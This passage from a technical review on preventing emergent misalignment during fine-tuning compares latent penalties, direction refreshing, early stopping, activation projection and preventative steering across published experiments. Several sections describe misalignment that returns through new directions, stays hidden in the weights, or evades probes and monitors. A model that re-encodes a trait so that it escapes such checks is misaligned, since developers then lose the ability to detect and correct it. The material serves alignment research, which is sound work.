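The edit did not raise the onset dose. The doses were 0.075 apart, so the test could have missed a small difference. The slopes give a more precise comparison. The edited model responded 1.21 times as strongly as the original (confidence interval 1.12 to 1.37), whereas successful removal should have given a ratio below 1. The random direction had almost no effect, so the response did not come from disturbing the activations in general.

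Nadaf also extracted the persona direction again from the edited model to check whether the trait had moved. About 97% of the new direction lay inside the subspace that the edit was supposed to clear, so the trait had stayed where it was. This was probably because the edit changed only 6 of the 96 matrices that write to the residual stream, and the others could still write into the subspace.

The test is limited because it adds the direction to the activations by hand, so it mainly measures how strongly later layers respond to that direction. An edit that completely stopped the model from producing the direction could leave this response unchanged and would still look like suppression. The second extraction is therefore essential because it shows whether the model still produces the direction itself. The margins are also only an indirect measure of behaviour, since Nadaf did not generate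 any answers from the edited model.

Nadaf also gave the edited model an inoculation-style prompt without adding the direction. The margin rose, but the main text and appendix are inconsistent about whether it reached the onset threshold, so the result is weak evidence for a hidden trigger.

To apply the dose test to a penalised model, a developer would need to change the comparison and check whether the model needs a smaller dose than the original. The original model already responds to the persona direction even though it behaves well, so a trait penalty can't reasonably be expected to remove that response. If the penalised model needs a smaller dose, fine-tuning has moved it closer to misalignment even though its ordinary answers look safe. If the two doses are about equal, the penalty has probably kept the model as resistant to that direction as it was before. The model could still have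 become more sensitive to other directions, so the test should also include any new directions found after training.

### What to measure

Most of these tests require three models: the original, one fine-tuned without the penalty, and one fine-tuned with it on the same data for the same length of time. The developer should measure:

- misalignment, coherence, refusals and performance on the narrow task at regular intervals, continuing well past the planned end of training;
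- the penalised latents or directions on the evaluation prompts as well as on the training data;
- the original probe's AUROC and its error rate at the old threshold, followed by the AUROC of new linear and nonlinear probes;
- the change in misalignment after patching in the original model's activations at the penalised layer, and after steering against the old and new directions;
- misaligned answers to prompts that share the subject, format or system prompt of the training data, with enough samples to detect a rate below 1%;
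- the dose of each trait direction that brings out misalignment, with a random direction of equal size as a control.

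## Keeping a penalty working over longer training

Raising the penalty strength λ may only delay the return of misalignment, because misalignment came back in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's long runs even when λ was high. A developer can instead change what the penalty covers, which layers train, or how long training lasts.

### Recomputing the direction

If a model re-encodes a trait along a new direction, the developer can find that direction and penalise it. Fel and colleagues call this a refresh. In their bird classifier, they recomputed the background direction every 100 training steps by default and penalised the new direction instead. The calculation needs only the 64 pairs of images described earlier, so it adds little computation to training. Refreshing every 50 steps raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from about 85% to 95%.

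A refresh helps only if it comes before the model has rebuilt much of the concept. In the bird classifier, reliance on the background dropped sharply after each refresh but could grow back before the next one if the interval between them was longer.

The earlier model with two coordinates shows how much the interval matters. If the penalty completely blocks the first coordinate, the trait output through the second reaches 1 − e^(−0.04t) after time t. Suppose each refresh blocks the route in use, but the model always has another that works equally well. The trait output then climbs from zero after every refresh:

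| Time between refreshes | Trait output just before the next refresh |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.86 |

At a learning rate of 0.01, a time of 5 is 500 steps. Doubling the learning rate would halve that to 250 steps, so the developer would need to refresh twice as often to get the same result.

The trait output grows fastest just after a refresh, because blocking a route brings back the error that the route had removed, and this error drives re-encoding. In the bird classifier, the pressure to re-encode can fade because the classifier can learn to predict the label from the bird itself. With a dataset of bad advice, there may be no harmless feature to learn instead, in which case the developer would have to keep refreshing until training ends.

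Recomputing the direction is sometimes unnecessary. In the sycophancy experiment on OLMo 3, fixed and recomputed directions both worked, probably because the direction moved so little.

Refreshing the direction can also do damage. In Fel and colleagues' small networks, repeatedly deleting the concept's current direction either removed useful features as well or, with more frequent updates, led the network to encode the concept nonlinearly. Both risks are probably smaller with a penalty than with deletion. A probe refitted during training similarly has to follow a changing direction, and in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* the refitted probes turned by up to about 90°.

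### Penalising more latents

Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised the old and new latents together. This combined set of 100 latents kept its advantage over the first 20 across epochs and penalty strengths.

It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the new latents, because the second set was also five times as large. In the single-epoch experiments, sets of the same size worked about equally well whichever misaligned model they came from. A long run with 100 latents from the first search alone would help settle this.

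Widening the target this way takes a lot of work, because the developer has to let misalignment return, repeat the search (roughly another 44,000 steered answers) and then retrain. Ustaomeroglu and Qu have published their latent sets, which saves most of this work for anyone who uses the same model and autoencoder.

A larger set of latents also needs a smaller λ to keep training stable, perhaps partly because the BLOCK-EM penalty adds up the changes in all the latents. Going from 20 latents to 100 could raise the penalty fivefold at the same λ, so dividing λ by five is a reasonable starting point.

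### Freezing the layers after the penalty

The penalty's gradient stops at layer 20, so the later layers can learn to undo some of the penalty's effect. Ustaomeroglu and Qu therefore froze layers 21 to 32 in both their long runs and their one-epoch runs on bad financial advice.

Without a penalty, 38% of answers were misaligned, almost as many as when every layer was trainable. A strong penalty cut this to 3%, and incoherence stayed close to its unpenalised level at strengths up to λ = 50,000. When every layer was trainable, getting misalignment about that low had made 12% of answers incoherent. The models still learned to give bad financial advice about as well as before, and misalignment also fell on the other subjects.

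Freezing takes the least compute of these repairs because it needs no new search and leaves fewer weights to train. But misalignment still returned over several epochs, so freezing isn't enough for a long run. The narrow tasks were also fairly easy, and freezing more than a third of the layers might hurt performance more on a task that requires new skills.

BLOCK-EM worked much less well when it penalised the final layer, in both short and long runs, though the mismatched autoencoder may explain part of the gap. A final-layer penalty might seem harder to avoid, because its gradient reaches the whole model and no later layer can undo its effect, but Ustaomeroglu and Qu suggest that the trait is easier to control in the middle of the model than near its output. Penalising several middle layers, as Zhu and colleagues did, may block alternative routes better, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu propose this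 as future work.

### Stopping earlier

If a model learns the narrow task before it becomes misaligned, the developer can stop training between those two points. Schreiber and Goldstein looked for such a gap by training 12 open models on insecure code for about 40 updates. At about eight points in each run, they compared each model's alignment score with that of a copy trained on secure code. They treated the last checkpoint without a statistically significant difference as the safe place to stop.

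In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the models had learned 93% of the task on average by that checkpoint. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by update 8. Its alignment then deteriorated sharply, and the remaining updates, which made up most of the run, added very little skill.

The results were very different when Schreiber and Goldstein trained the models on reckless medical advice:

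| Result | Insecure code | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress at the last safe checkpoint | 93% of the task | 39% of the fall in training loss |
| Misaligned runs with a safe checkpoint at 90% progress or more | 5 of 7 | 0 of 12 |
| Runs with reduced truthfulness that had such a checkpoint | 11 of 13 | 4 of 7 |

The two measures of progress are not equivalent, but the contrast is too large for that to matter much. Schreiber and Goldstein explain it by saying that reckless medical advice closely resembles the behaviour their alignment test measures, while insecure code does not. Early stopping is therefore most likely to be enough when the narrow task is quick to learn and unlike the trait. When the training data is harmful advice, the model may learn the task and the trait together.

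Even in code training, two runs had no useful stopping point, because truthfulness fell when the model had learned at most 6% of the task.

A "safe" checkpoint may also be less safe than the label suggests, because the label only means that the test found no clear difference. At the end of one DeepSeek-V3.1-Base run, a gap of 1.34 points on a ten-point scale did not count as misalignment, while a more precisely measured gap of 1.02 points in Qwen3-235B did. Choosing the latest checkpoint that passes also favours checkpoints that passed by luck.

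Schreiber and Goldstein also tested two early-stopped models with system prompts that encouraged bad behaviour. Under an "evil" prompt, 45% of the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1's answers were misaligned, compared with 36% for the version trained on secure code and 74% for the fully trained version. Under several such prompts, 43% to 48% of the early-stopped Qwen3-235B's answers were misaligned, close to the fully trained version's 52% to 53% and well above the 21% to 27% for the version trained on secure code. Early stopping seems to have largely prevented the trait in DeepSeek-V3.1 but mostly hidden it in Qwen3-235B.

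Some fine-tuning services don't give access to checkpoints, but a lower learning rate may have a similar effect to stopping training early. Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o at 3% of the default rate, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. Zhang and colleagues failed to find a better schedule, so a low learning rate may help mainly because the model fits the data less closely, as it does when training stops early.

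When a model is trained on bad medical advice, there is no gap between learning the task and becoming misaligned, but a penalty could create one. Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated BLOCK-EM on bad health advice and again reduced misalignment over one epoch, while the model still learned to give the advice. If the penalty delays misalignment for long enough, the developer can stop training before it returns.

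### A schedule for one run

The schedule below combines these results. No study has tested it as a whole, and its thresholds are starting points to adjust in a trial run. Suppose a developer plans to train a 32-layer model for at most two epochs on 6,000 examples, in batches of 64 (about 94 updates per epoch). The penalty applies to a difference-of-means direction at layer 20, and layers 21 to 32 stay frozen.

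| When | What to log | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| During a comparison run without the penalty | Misalignment, narrow-task score and movement of the trait direction | Note where the task score levels off. If the model stays aligned, leave out the penalty |
| Every 10 updates | Cosine similarity between the current and penalised directions, and trait scores on neutral prompts | If the similarity is below 0.9 and lower than in the comparison run, add the current direction to the penalty, at most once every 25 updates |
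| Every 25 updates, or when the trait scores raise an alarm | Misalignment, incoherence and refusals in 500 answers, and narrow-task score | If 10 or more answers are misaligned, stop and return to the last checkpoint that passed |
| When the task score comes within 5% of its level in the comparison run | The full set of tests from the previous section | Stop, even if every reading looks safe |

If the old and new directions have a similarity of 0.9, a squared penalty on the old one counts 0.9², or 81%, of the squared movement along the new one. The 25-update minimum is a guess, because Fel and colleagues' intervals of 50 to 100 steps come from an image model with a different learning rate. If the similarity falls below 0.9 again before the next refresh is due, the model is re-encoding the trait too quickly. Lowering the learning rate is then probably safer than refreshing more often.

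Fel and colleagues replaced the old direction at each refresh. The schedule here keeps the old direction alongside the new one, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu did with many of their latents, so that the model can't simply go back to it. Each added direction restricts what the model can learn, so the developer should check the task score after every refresh.

The trait scores come from Nghiem and colleagues, who measured movement along seven trait directions every 10 updates. Their monitor uses the activations on 115 neutral prompts, so the model doesn't have to generate any answers. It predicts the misalignment rate from these scores and raises an alarm when the predicted rate is above 6%. On 468 checkpoints from datasets not used to build it, the monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and gave false alarms on 2.0% of the safe ones. In 20 of the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm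 came no later than the change in behaviour.

The monitor has to be calibrated for each model using earlier runs with known misalignment rates, and it may need recalibrating for longer training or full fine-tuning. Nghiem and colleagues did not test it on models trained with a trait penalty, and the penalty might suppress the same directions that the monitor measures. An alarm is therefore a good reason to test behaviour early, but planned tests are still needed when there is no alarm.

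The threshold of 10 misaligned answers in 500 is a rate of 2%. A model with a true rate of 0.5% would rarely reach it by chance, while one with a rate of 5% almost always would. A penalty value near zero does not justify further training.

If the misalignment threshold stops the run before the model has learned enough of the task, the developer can look for new directions or latents in the checkpoint that failed. The next run should start from the original model, with these added to the penalty's target and a smaller λ. If the answers become incoherent while misalignment stays low, λ is probably too high.

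## Projecting the direction out during training

A developer can avoid choosing a penalty strength by deleting the trait direction from the model's activations during training. The task loss stays the same, but later layers never receive the deleted component, so they can't use it to fit the data.

### How projection changes training

As described earlier, projection along a trait direction v of length one replaces every activation h at a chosen layer with

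h′ = h − (h·v)v

For example, if v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the dot product h·v is 2, so h′ is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), and the dot product of h′ with v is zero. The formula for deleting several directions at once is h′ = h − UUᵀh, where the columns of the matrix U are perpendicular directions of length one.

Projection also changes the gradient. If g is the gradient of the loss at h′, the gradient at h is g − (g·v)v, because the projection's matrix, I − vvᵀ, is its own transpose. For example, if g is (1, 2), the gradient that reaches the earlier layers is (−0.32, 0.24), which also has no component along v. The earlier layers therefore get no gradient through this point that would make them write more or less along v. The weights that would read v in the next layer get no gradient either, because their input along v is always zero.

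This applies only where the projection acts. Later layers can write along v again, so researchers often project at several layers.

Projection adds negligible computation. Deleting four directions from an activation of 5,120 numbers takes about 41,000 multiplications per token, while one layer of a 14-billion-parameter model takes hundreds of millions. Unlike a penalty on change, projection doesn't need a second forward pass through the original model. But projection can fail silently. If the code that edits the activations never runs, the result is an ordinary fine-tuned model. Nadaf therefore confirmed after the first update that the projection had run.

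Researchers usually switch the projection off before testing the finished model. Any improvement must then come from the trained weights, and users can run the model without special code.

### Why it might work better than a penalty

A penalty lets the model keep some movement along v if this lowers the task loss enough. Projection rules this out, because a larger component along v has no effect on later layers. The projection must remove the whole component, because if it removed only 90%, the model could pass on the same signal by making the component ten times as large.

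A penalty also adds a term to the loss, and training lowers that term in any way that works, including by moving the trait into other directions. Under projection, only the task loss can push the trait there, because projection adds no term to the loss and the component along the projected-out direction is zero whatever the weights are.

The projection also leaves the deleted component largely untrained. In the linear model that Fel and colleagues analysed, the old encoding of the concept stays frozen while the projection is applied, so it would return unchanged when the projection is switched off. A probe trained on the original model might therefore still work afterwards. In a deep network the encoding is only approximately frozen, because changes in early layers can alter what later layers write along v.

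### Projection as the limit of a penalty

These differences may matter less than they seem, because a penalty on a component approaches a projection as its strength grows without limit. *The Matching Principle* (Rajput, 2026) proves a version of this for a linear model. The penalty in that paper limits how much a model's internal representation moves when its input changes in chosen directions. At strength λ, it multiplies the model's response along a fully penalised direction by 1/(1 + 2λ). The response falls to about 5% of its original size at λ = 10 and 0.5% at λ = 100, and it reaches zero only in the limit.

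The response along a direction that the penalty misses stays at 100% for every λ. Rajput also shows that, to first order, the penalty has no effect on such a direction, so any pressure to change it must come from the task loss. When the training data reward a trait, the task loss favours using the missed direction. Projection has the same limitation. In the earlier two-coordinate model, an infinitely strong penalty slowed the trait's return only slightly.

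Not every trait penalty turns into this projection, though. The penalties of Zhu and colleagues and of Ustaomeroglu and Qu measure change from the original model. At infinite strength, a squared penalty on change would hold the component at its original value, h⁰·v, and leave it otherwise intact. The equivalent hard constraint is

h′ = h − ((h − h⁰)·v)v

This would preserve the model's ordinary uses of the direction, such as recognising a malicious request, but would require a second forward pass to compute h⁰. Nadaf's projection deletes the whole component, including whatever the original model used it for.

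Rajput also compared hard and soft constraints on small images of clothing. The test images contained noise along 16 directions Rajput had chosen. A hard projection that removed those directions raised accuracy from 39.9% to 75.8%, while removing 16 wrong directions gave only 44.1%. In separate runs, a soft penalty on the correct directions raised accuracy from 44.0% to 64.6%.

The hard version improved accuracy by 36 percentage points and the soft one by 21, but Rajput leaves open whether a better soft penalty could close the gap. The hard version also required knowing the exact noise directions, which a developer normally would not know. More importantly, the noise had no bearing on the correct label, so training did not push the model to rebuild it elsewhere. The experiment shows the benefit of a complete constraint under that condition, but fine-tuning on harmful data is a harder test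 because the data does push against the constraint.

### Projection on insecure code

Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025. They first fine-tune a model on the harmful data and compare its activations with those of the original model. They look for candidate directions with a sparse autoencoder or with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. A person then reads text that strongly activates each candidate and picks the directions that seem to represent unwanted concepts. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the original model again while projecting those directions out.

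According to the summary in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026), CAFT with PCA cut misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct. Casademunt and colleagues tested both models with the projection switched off.

Nadaf points out that the reduction in misalignment varied severalfold, depending on the model and on how the researchers found the directions. A person also had to select the directions. When Casademunt and colleagues projected out the leading PCA directions without checking what those directions represented, misalignment disappeared, but the model also failed to learn the intended task. They got the same reduction by adding 100 harmless examples to the training data, so CAFT is mainly useful when a developer can't change the data.

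Drake and Eberstadt tried a simpler version with a single direction. They trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 6,000 examples of insecure code for one epoch, using rank-32 LoRA. The persona direction came from the activations of models that had already become misaligned on this data. In the new run, they projected it out of a band of late layers on every forward pass. They then switched the projection off and sampled 800 answers to eight questions unrelated to code:

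| Direction projected out during training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.75% |
| Random | 4.4% |
| Persona | 1.6% |

These rates correspond to about 38, 35 and 13 answers. The counts are small, but the result held up when Drake and Eberstadt repeated the experiment. Across three training seeds, projecting out the persona direction left 0.8% to 2.0% of coherent prose answers misaligned, compared with 5.1% to 10.0% for a random direction. The persona direction came from answers to the same eight questions used in the test, so the projection might work less well on new questions.

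The model kept most of the coding habit it was trained on, writing insecure code 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% after training with the random projection. However, in the paper's experiment on inoculation prompting, ordinary fine-tuning produced insecure code in 27.8% of coherent code samples. Unless the two experiments counted insecure code differently, projecting out any direction, even a random one, may have weakened the habit.

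Inoculation prompting reduced misalignment from 4.75% to 0.0% in this set-up, and it doesn't require finding a direction. But Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models can still misbehave when a prompt resembles the one used in training.

Drake and Eberstadt argue that projection works because the persona is a shortcut. When they pushed the original model's activations along the persona direction, the loss on insecure code fell at a rate of 0.52 per unit of movement, compared with 0.37 for secure code and about zero for a random direction. Adopting the persona therefore makes insecure code somewhat easier to predict. If projection blocks this shortcut, the model can still learn to write insecure code as a separate habit.

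Their comparison with full fine-tuning fits this explanation. On the same data, models trained with LoRA gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time on average over four seeds, compared with 0.3% for full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the coding habit directly, so it gains little from the persona. If they are right, projection should work best when a harmless solution is available and the trait is only easier to learn. This matches the earlier analysis of when rerouting should not happen.

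### Projection on bad advice

Bad advice is a more difficult case, because the narrow task is itself an example of the trait. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice while projecting out the persona subspace extracted from the original model, with up to four directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. The results below combine three training seeds, with 2,100 answers in each row. Adherence is the share of answers to financial questions that were bad in the way the training data taught:

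| Subspace projected out during training | Misaligned answers | Adherence to narrow task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 0.902 |
| Random | 27.5% | 0.894 |
| Persona | 0.0% | 0.000 |

Average coherence, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 85.9 without projection to 96.3 with the persona projection, so incoherent text does not explain the 0.0% misalignment. In another run on reckless sports advice, misalignment was again 0.0% with the projection and 25.9% without it.

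But the projection also removed the narrow behaviour completely. Adherence fell by 90 percentage points, when Nadaf had decided beforehand to accept a loss of at most five.

The two measures use the same score, so this loss isn't independent evidence that projection damages the model's skills. A judge model rated each answer's alignment from 0 to 100. An answer to a general question counted as misaligned below 30, and an answer to a financial question counted as adherent below 50. Anything that made every answer better aligned would therefore lower both measures. A model fine-tuned on harmless data kept full adherence under the same projection, but this is no more informative, because a well-aligned answer counts as adherent for that model.

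A developer who wants a model that gives bad financial advice but otherwise behaves well would not get one by projecting the direction out during training. BLOCK-EM preserved the bad advice much better, with a loss of about 4% on the narrow task. Many developers would be glad to lose the bad advice, and for them projection is the better method in this comparison. The habit of writing insecure code is easier to separate from the trait than the habit of giving bad financial advice, which may be why more of the trained habit survived in Drake and Eberstadt's experiment.

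It is less certain that the result depends on the persona in particular. Nadaf's random subspace had as many dimensions as the persona subspace but contained much less of the activations' squared length. A random four-dimensional subspace contains on average only 4/5,120, or 0.08%, of it. The comparison therefore can't rule out that deleting any subspace with a large share of the squared length would have the same effect. The CAFT result makes this a serious possibility, because deleting the leading PCA directions without selecting among them also removed both the misalignment and the narrow task.

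A better control would be a subspace unrelated to the trait that accounts for as much of the activations as the persona subspace does. Nadaf did not run this control. A developer could build the subspace from PCA directions that represent something harmless, such as text formatting, and check whether projecting them out leaves misalignment unchanged.

The timing of the projection also matters. Projecting the persona subspace out of Nadaf's already misaligned model removed only 36% of its misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt had a similar result with a model they had fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Deleting the model's own persona direction from a band of layers while it answered questions reduced misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%, and deleting a random direction did not reduce it. Because the model was already trained, this result doesn't show that projection during full fine-tuning on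 bad advice would work, although Nadaf groups it with projections during training. In the same setting, pushing activations away from the persona direction during training increased misalignment, as the next section describes.

### Why projecting the weight gradients fails

A developer might try to get the same protection by editing the weight updates instead of the activations. In LoRA's correction, s·BA, the columns of B determine which directions the correction can write to. Nadaf combined the persona directions from the three layers into a matrix U and replaced the gradient of B at every step with

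(I − UUᵀ) × gradient of B

The filter stopped the trained corrections from writing directly into the persona subspace, but misalignment stayed at about 27%, the same as without the filter. Adherence to the narrow task also barely changed, at 0.819 with the filter and 0.801 without it.

The likely reason is that a model can produce the same activation in many ways. The filter stops the LoRA corrections from writing into the subspace directly, but they can still change the activations in other directions, which can cause the original weights of a later layer to write into the subspace. Projecting the activations removes the component in the subspace however it arose.

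Nadaf also tried the opposite filter, which kept only the part of each update inside the subspace. The resulting model gave 11.5% misaligned answers and had an adherence of 0.507. Writing directly into the subspace can therefore cause some misalignment, but training can also produce misalignment without it. The weight experiments trained only the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, while the activation experiments trained seven kinds of matrix, so each result is best compared with its own control.

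Another constraint on the weights did only slightly better. Nadaf took three models that were already misaligned, found eight directions that their weight changes shared, and prevented a new fine-tune from writing into them. Misalignment fell from 22.6% to 20.9%. The constraint also weakened the model's ability to portray a harmful author on request, which matters to developers who need a model to write convincing villains. A log-probability measure of that ability fell from 9.31 to 3.50, while an equal constraint on random directions left it at 9.56.

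### When a deleted concept stays usable

Researchers used projection to remove concepts from activations well before they applied it to emergent misalignment. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a linear probe for a concept, projects out the direction the probe uses, and repeats both steps on what remains until new probes can't detect the concept. This finds directions that a single probe would miss, but each round deletes more of the activation.

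LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes all linearly readable information about a concept in one step. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) describes it as a projection that uses whitening, meaning that it rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. For a concept with two values, such as land and water, LEACE works out as

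h′ = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·v)] v

Here v is the difference of means, μ is the average activation, and w is Σ⁻¹v, the direction a least-squares probe would learn. LEACE uses the probe's direction to estimate how much of the concept is present, then subtracts that amount along the difference of means. Afterwards, the average activation is the same for both values of the concept, so no linear probe can separate them on the data used to fit the formula. Ordinary projection along the difference of means also makes the averages equal, but LEACE changes the activations as little as possible on average.

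Neither method removes information that lies outside the average activations. Fel and colleagues used LEACE to delete the background from the ninth layer of their DINOv2 bird classifier. A nonlinear probe could still read the background there, although a new linear probe largely failed and the original one did even worse, with an AUROC of 0.44. LEACE had made the average activations for land and water backgrounds equal, but their covariances still differed.

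Deletion also improved the classifier's behaviour less than a penalty did. At this layer, the reliance penalties of Fel and colleagues raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from about 52% to between 86% and 94%, and all of them did better than projection, INLP and LEACE. The penalties also kept the original probe's AUROC at 0.98 or above. A hard constraint is therefore not always safer than a soft one, since penalising the classifier's use of the background helped more at this layer than deleting every linear trace of it.

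Deletion worked much better when Fel and colleagues froze the layers before it. The classifier then did nearly as well as one trained on data where birds appeared on both backgrounds. Frozen layers can't learn a new way to encode the background, so the deletion stays effective. This suggests that a developer who uses projection on a language model could freeze the layers before it, if the remaining layers can still learn the task. That would need its own test, because the frozen layers in the BLOCK-EM experiment came after the penalty. Even with the early layers frozen, later ones could still produce the trait without the deleted direction.

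After training with projection, a developer should test new linear probes at the next few layers and a nonlinear probe at the projected layer. If a concept is undetectable at one layer but detectable again two layers later, the projection did not remove it from the model.

### Longer training and hidden learning

Nadaf ran the longest of these language-model tests, at two epochs. With the persona subspace projected out throughout training, 0.024% of answers were misaligned, compared with 25.3% after two epochs of ordinary fine-tuning. Each figure comes from 700 answers. The score is an average over 83 groups of prompts, and a single misaligned answer to one of the eight main questions would produce a score of 0.024%. In a separate one-epoch run, tests at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through found no misaligned answers.

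By contrast, misalignment returned to about 32% after two epochs in one of Ustaomeroglu and Qu's long BLOCK-EM runs. Nadaf plausibly attributes this to the difference between a soft penalty and a hard projection, but BLOCK-EM also acted on 20 latents at one layer of a Llama model, while Nadaf deleted a subspace at three layers of a Qwen model. A fair test would apply both methods to the same directions and layers in the same model, and train for more than two epochs.

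There is also a less reassuring explanation for the zero. The model may have learned the trait through other directions during training, then stopped showing it when Nadaf switched the projection off. The model with two coordinates shows how this could happen. Its trait output is a + 0.2b, and the data reward an output of 1. Suppose the original model is cautious, with a = −1 and b = 0, and the developer projects out a:

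| Stage | a as later layers receive it | b | Trait output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Start of training, projection on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| End of training, projection on | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Finished model, projection off | −1 | 5 | 0 |

By the end of training, the model has learned everything the data rewarded. Switching the projection off restores the cautious component, which cancels the trait, so the finished model looks much safer than it was during training. This could explain why Nadaf's model gave sound financial advice after a full training run on bad advice. It would mean the trait was still in the weights.

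Nadaf tested these models only with the projection off, so the results can't show whether this happened. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiment, the model continued to write insecure code, which is some evidence that behaviour learned under projection can survive its removal. But this evidence concerns the narrow task, and their projection may still have hidden some of the broader trait.

A developer can check for hidden learning in two ways. The first is to compare the training loss with that of an ordinary run. If the loss falls about as far, the model has found another way to fit the bad advice. The second is to test the finished model with the projection on and off. If misalignment is high only with the projection on, the component restored by turning it off is masking the trait. A prompt or a later round of fine-tuning that weakened this component could bring the trait out.

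## Adding or subtracting the trait direction during training

Projection can change what a model learns by changing the activations that later layers receive during training. Preventative steering does this deliberately. It adds the trait direction while the model trains on bad data and removes it afterwards, so that the weights don't need to encode the trait as strongly to fit the data. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, using difference-of-means directions that they call persona vectors.

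### A one-dimensional example

Suppose an activation has a single coordinate, h, which measures the trait. It starts at 0, and the training data reward a trait level of 1. Steering adds a fixed amount s during training, so the loss is

½(1 − h − s)²

Gradient descent changes h until the error is zero, which happens at h = 1 − s. The result depends on what steering supplies:

| Amount added in training (s) | What the weights learn (h) | Trait level with steering on | Trait level with steering off |
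|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The model fits the data equally well whether the direction is added, subtracted or left out. When it is added, the weights don't need to learn the trait, so the trait disappears when steering stops. Subtracting the direction makes the weights learn to compensate, and the finished model shows the trait twice as strongly as with no steering. A penalty of λh² without steering can't have this effect, because h settles at 1/(1 + 2λ), which is always between 0 and 1.

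Preventative steering also works better than a penalty when there is another route to the trait. In the earlier model with two coordinates, the penalty left an error that pushed the trait into the unpenalised coordinate. If steering adds 1 to the main coordinate instead, the error is zero from the start, so neither coordinate moves.

The example also implies that the starting point doesn't matter. If a model already has h = 1, training with s = 1 brings h back to 0.

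### Steering strength

Experiments in *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) support this last prediction. In the main test, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on 4,681 malicious answers for three epochs. A judge model then scored how evil the trained model's answers were, from 0 to 100. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score from 0 to 91.7. Adding the "evil" direction at layer 20 during training held it to 33.3 at a strength of 2 and 2.8 at a strength of 9, while a random vector of equal size had almost no effect.

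They then took the model that had scored 91.7 and trained it again on the same data. Without steering, its score stayed at about 91. Steering lowered the score by 61 points at a strength of 2 and by 88 points at a strength of 9. At each strength, the reduction was within three points of the increase that the same steering had prevented in the original model. The final score depended on the steering strength and hardly at all on the starting score.

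The example is also too simple because it implies that the weights have nothing to learn at the strength where the loss on the bad data is lowest. That strength was 0.75 before training, yet a model trained at a strength of 1 still scored 63.3. The direction probably supplies only part of what the malicious answers require, and the weights learn the rest.

Stronger steering seems to help by adding too much of the trait direction, which training then counteracts. After training at a steering strength of 2, the model gave much more evil answers than the original model, even though its own activations lay less far along the evil direction. Some of the trait had therefore probably moved outside that direction, and the reduced component along it may have been masking part of the trait. Developers should look for new trait directions after preventative steering, as they should after a penalty.

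Grant and colleagues also propose checking, before training, whether the gradient pushes activations towards the trait and whether adding the direction reverses that push. The check takes one forward and one backward pass over a few hundred examples. It correctly predicted that the evil direction would protect against sycophancy but that the sycophancy direction would barely protect against evil. But it also predicted that steering would work against hallucination (making up facts) in the same model, and steering lowered the score only from 99.3 to 86.0. A favourable result makes a direction worth trying, but the finished model still needs testing.

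### The cost to harmless learning

In follow-up experiments, Chen and colleagues tested preventative steering on harmless training data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ordinary medical answers, and separately on answers the model had written itself, while adding trait directions at every layer. The evil score stayed at zero, and the sycophancy and hallucination scores fell from their original levels to about zero. This matches the one-dimensional example, in which adding 1 when the training target is 0 trains the weights to contribute −1. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, barely changed.

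They also taught the model 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on these facts from about 6% to 93% but made it hallucinate more on other questions. Preventative steering at a strength of 1.25 returned hallucination to its original level and left accuracy on the new facts at 79%. Subtracting the direction from the finished model returned hallucination to that level only at a strength of 2, which reduced accuracy to 37% and substantially lowered MMLU scores.

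Steering during training can also keep a model from learning useful things that MMLU doesn't measure. When Grant and colleagues put all the malicious answers in capital letters, ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to write 99% of its letters in capitals. Steering at a strength of 2 reduced this to 51%, and a strength of 9 reduced it to 9%. The settings that prevented nearly all of the evil also prevented most of this harmless habit.

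Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) found in three models that adding the trait direction during training can also change safety (*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*). They trained each model on data that encouraged sycophancy or hallucination and added the matching direction at one layer. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points as they raised the steering strength from 0 to 3. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, steering meant to prevent hallucination reduced the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark from 72.3% to 4.4%, although the model still hallucinated heavily.

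That change is welcome, but steering against sycophancy raised the success rate on the same benchmark from 8.2% to 11.9% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen2.5-14B, it left this rate unchanged, but compliance with unsafe prompts on another test rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences could be noise. Tang and colleagues suggest that training on the hallucination data had itself weakened refusals, and that steering mostly counteracted this.

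Their results also cast doubt on how well the method prevents hallucination. At a strength of 3, the hallucination score was still at least 70 in every model. Chen and colleagues may have succeeded because they steered every layer, or because training on true facts encourages hallucination less than training on invented ones.

### Asking for the trait in the prompt

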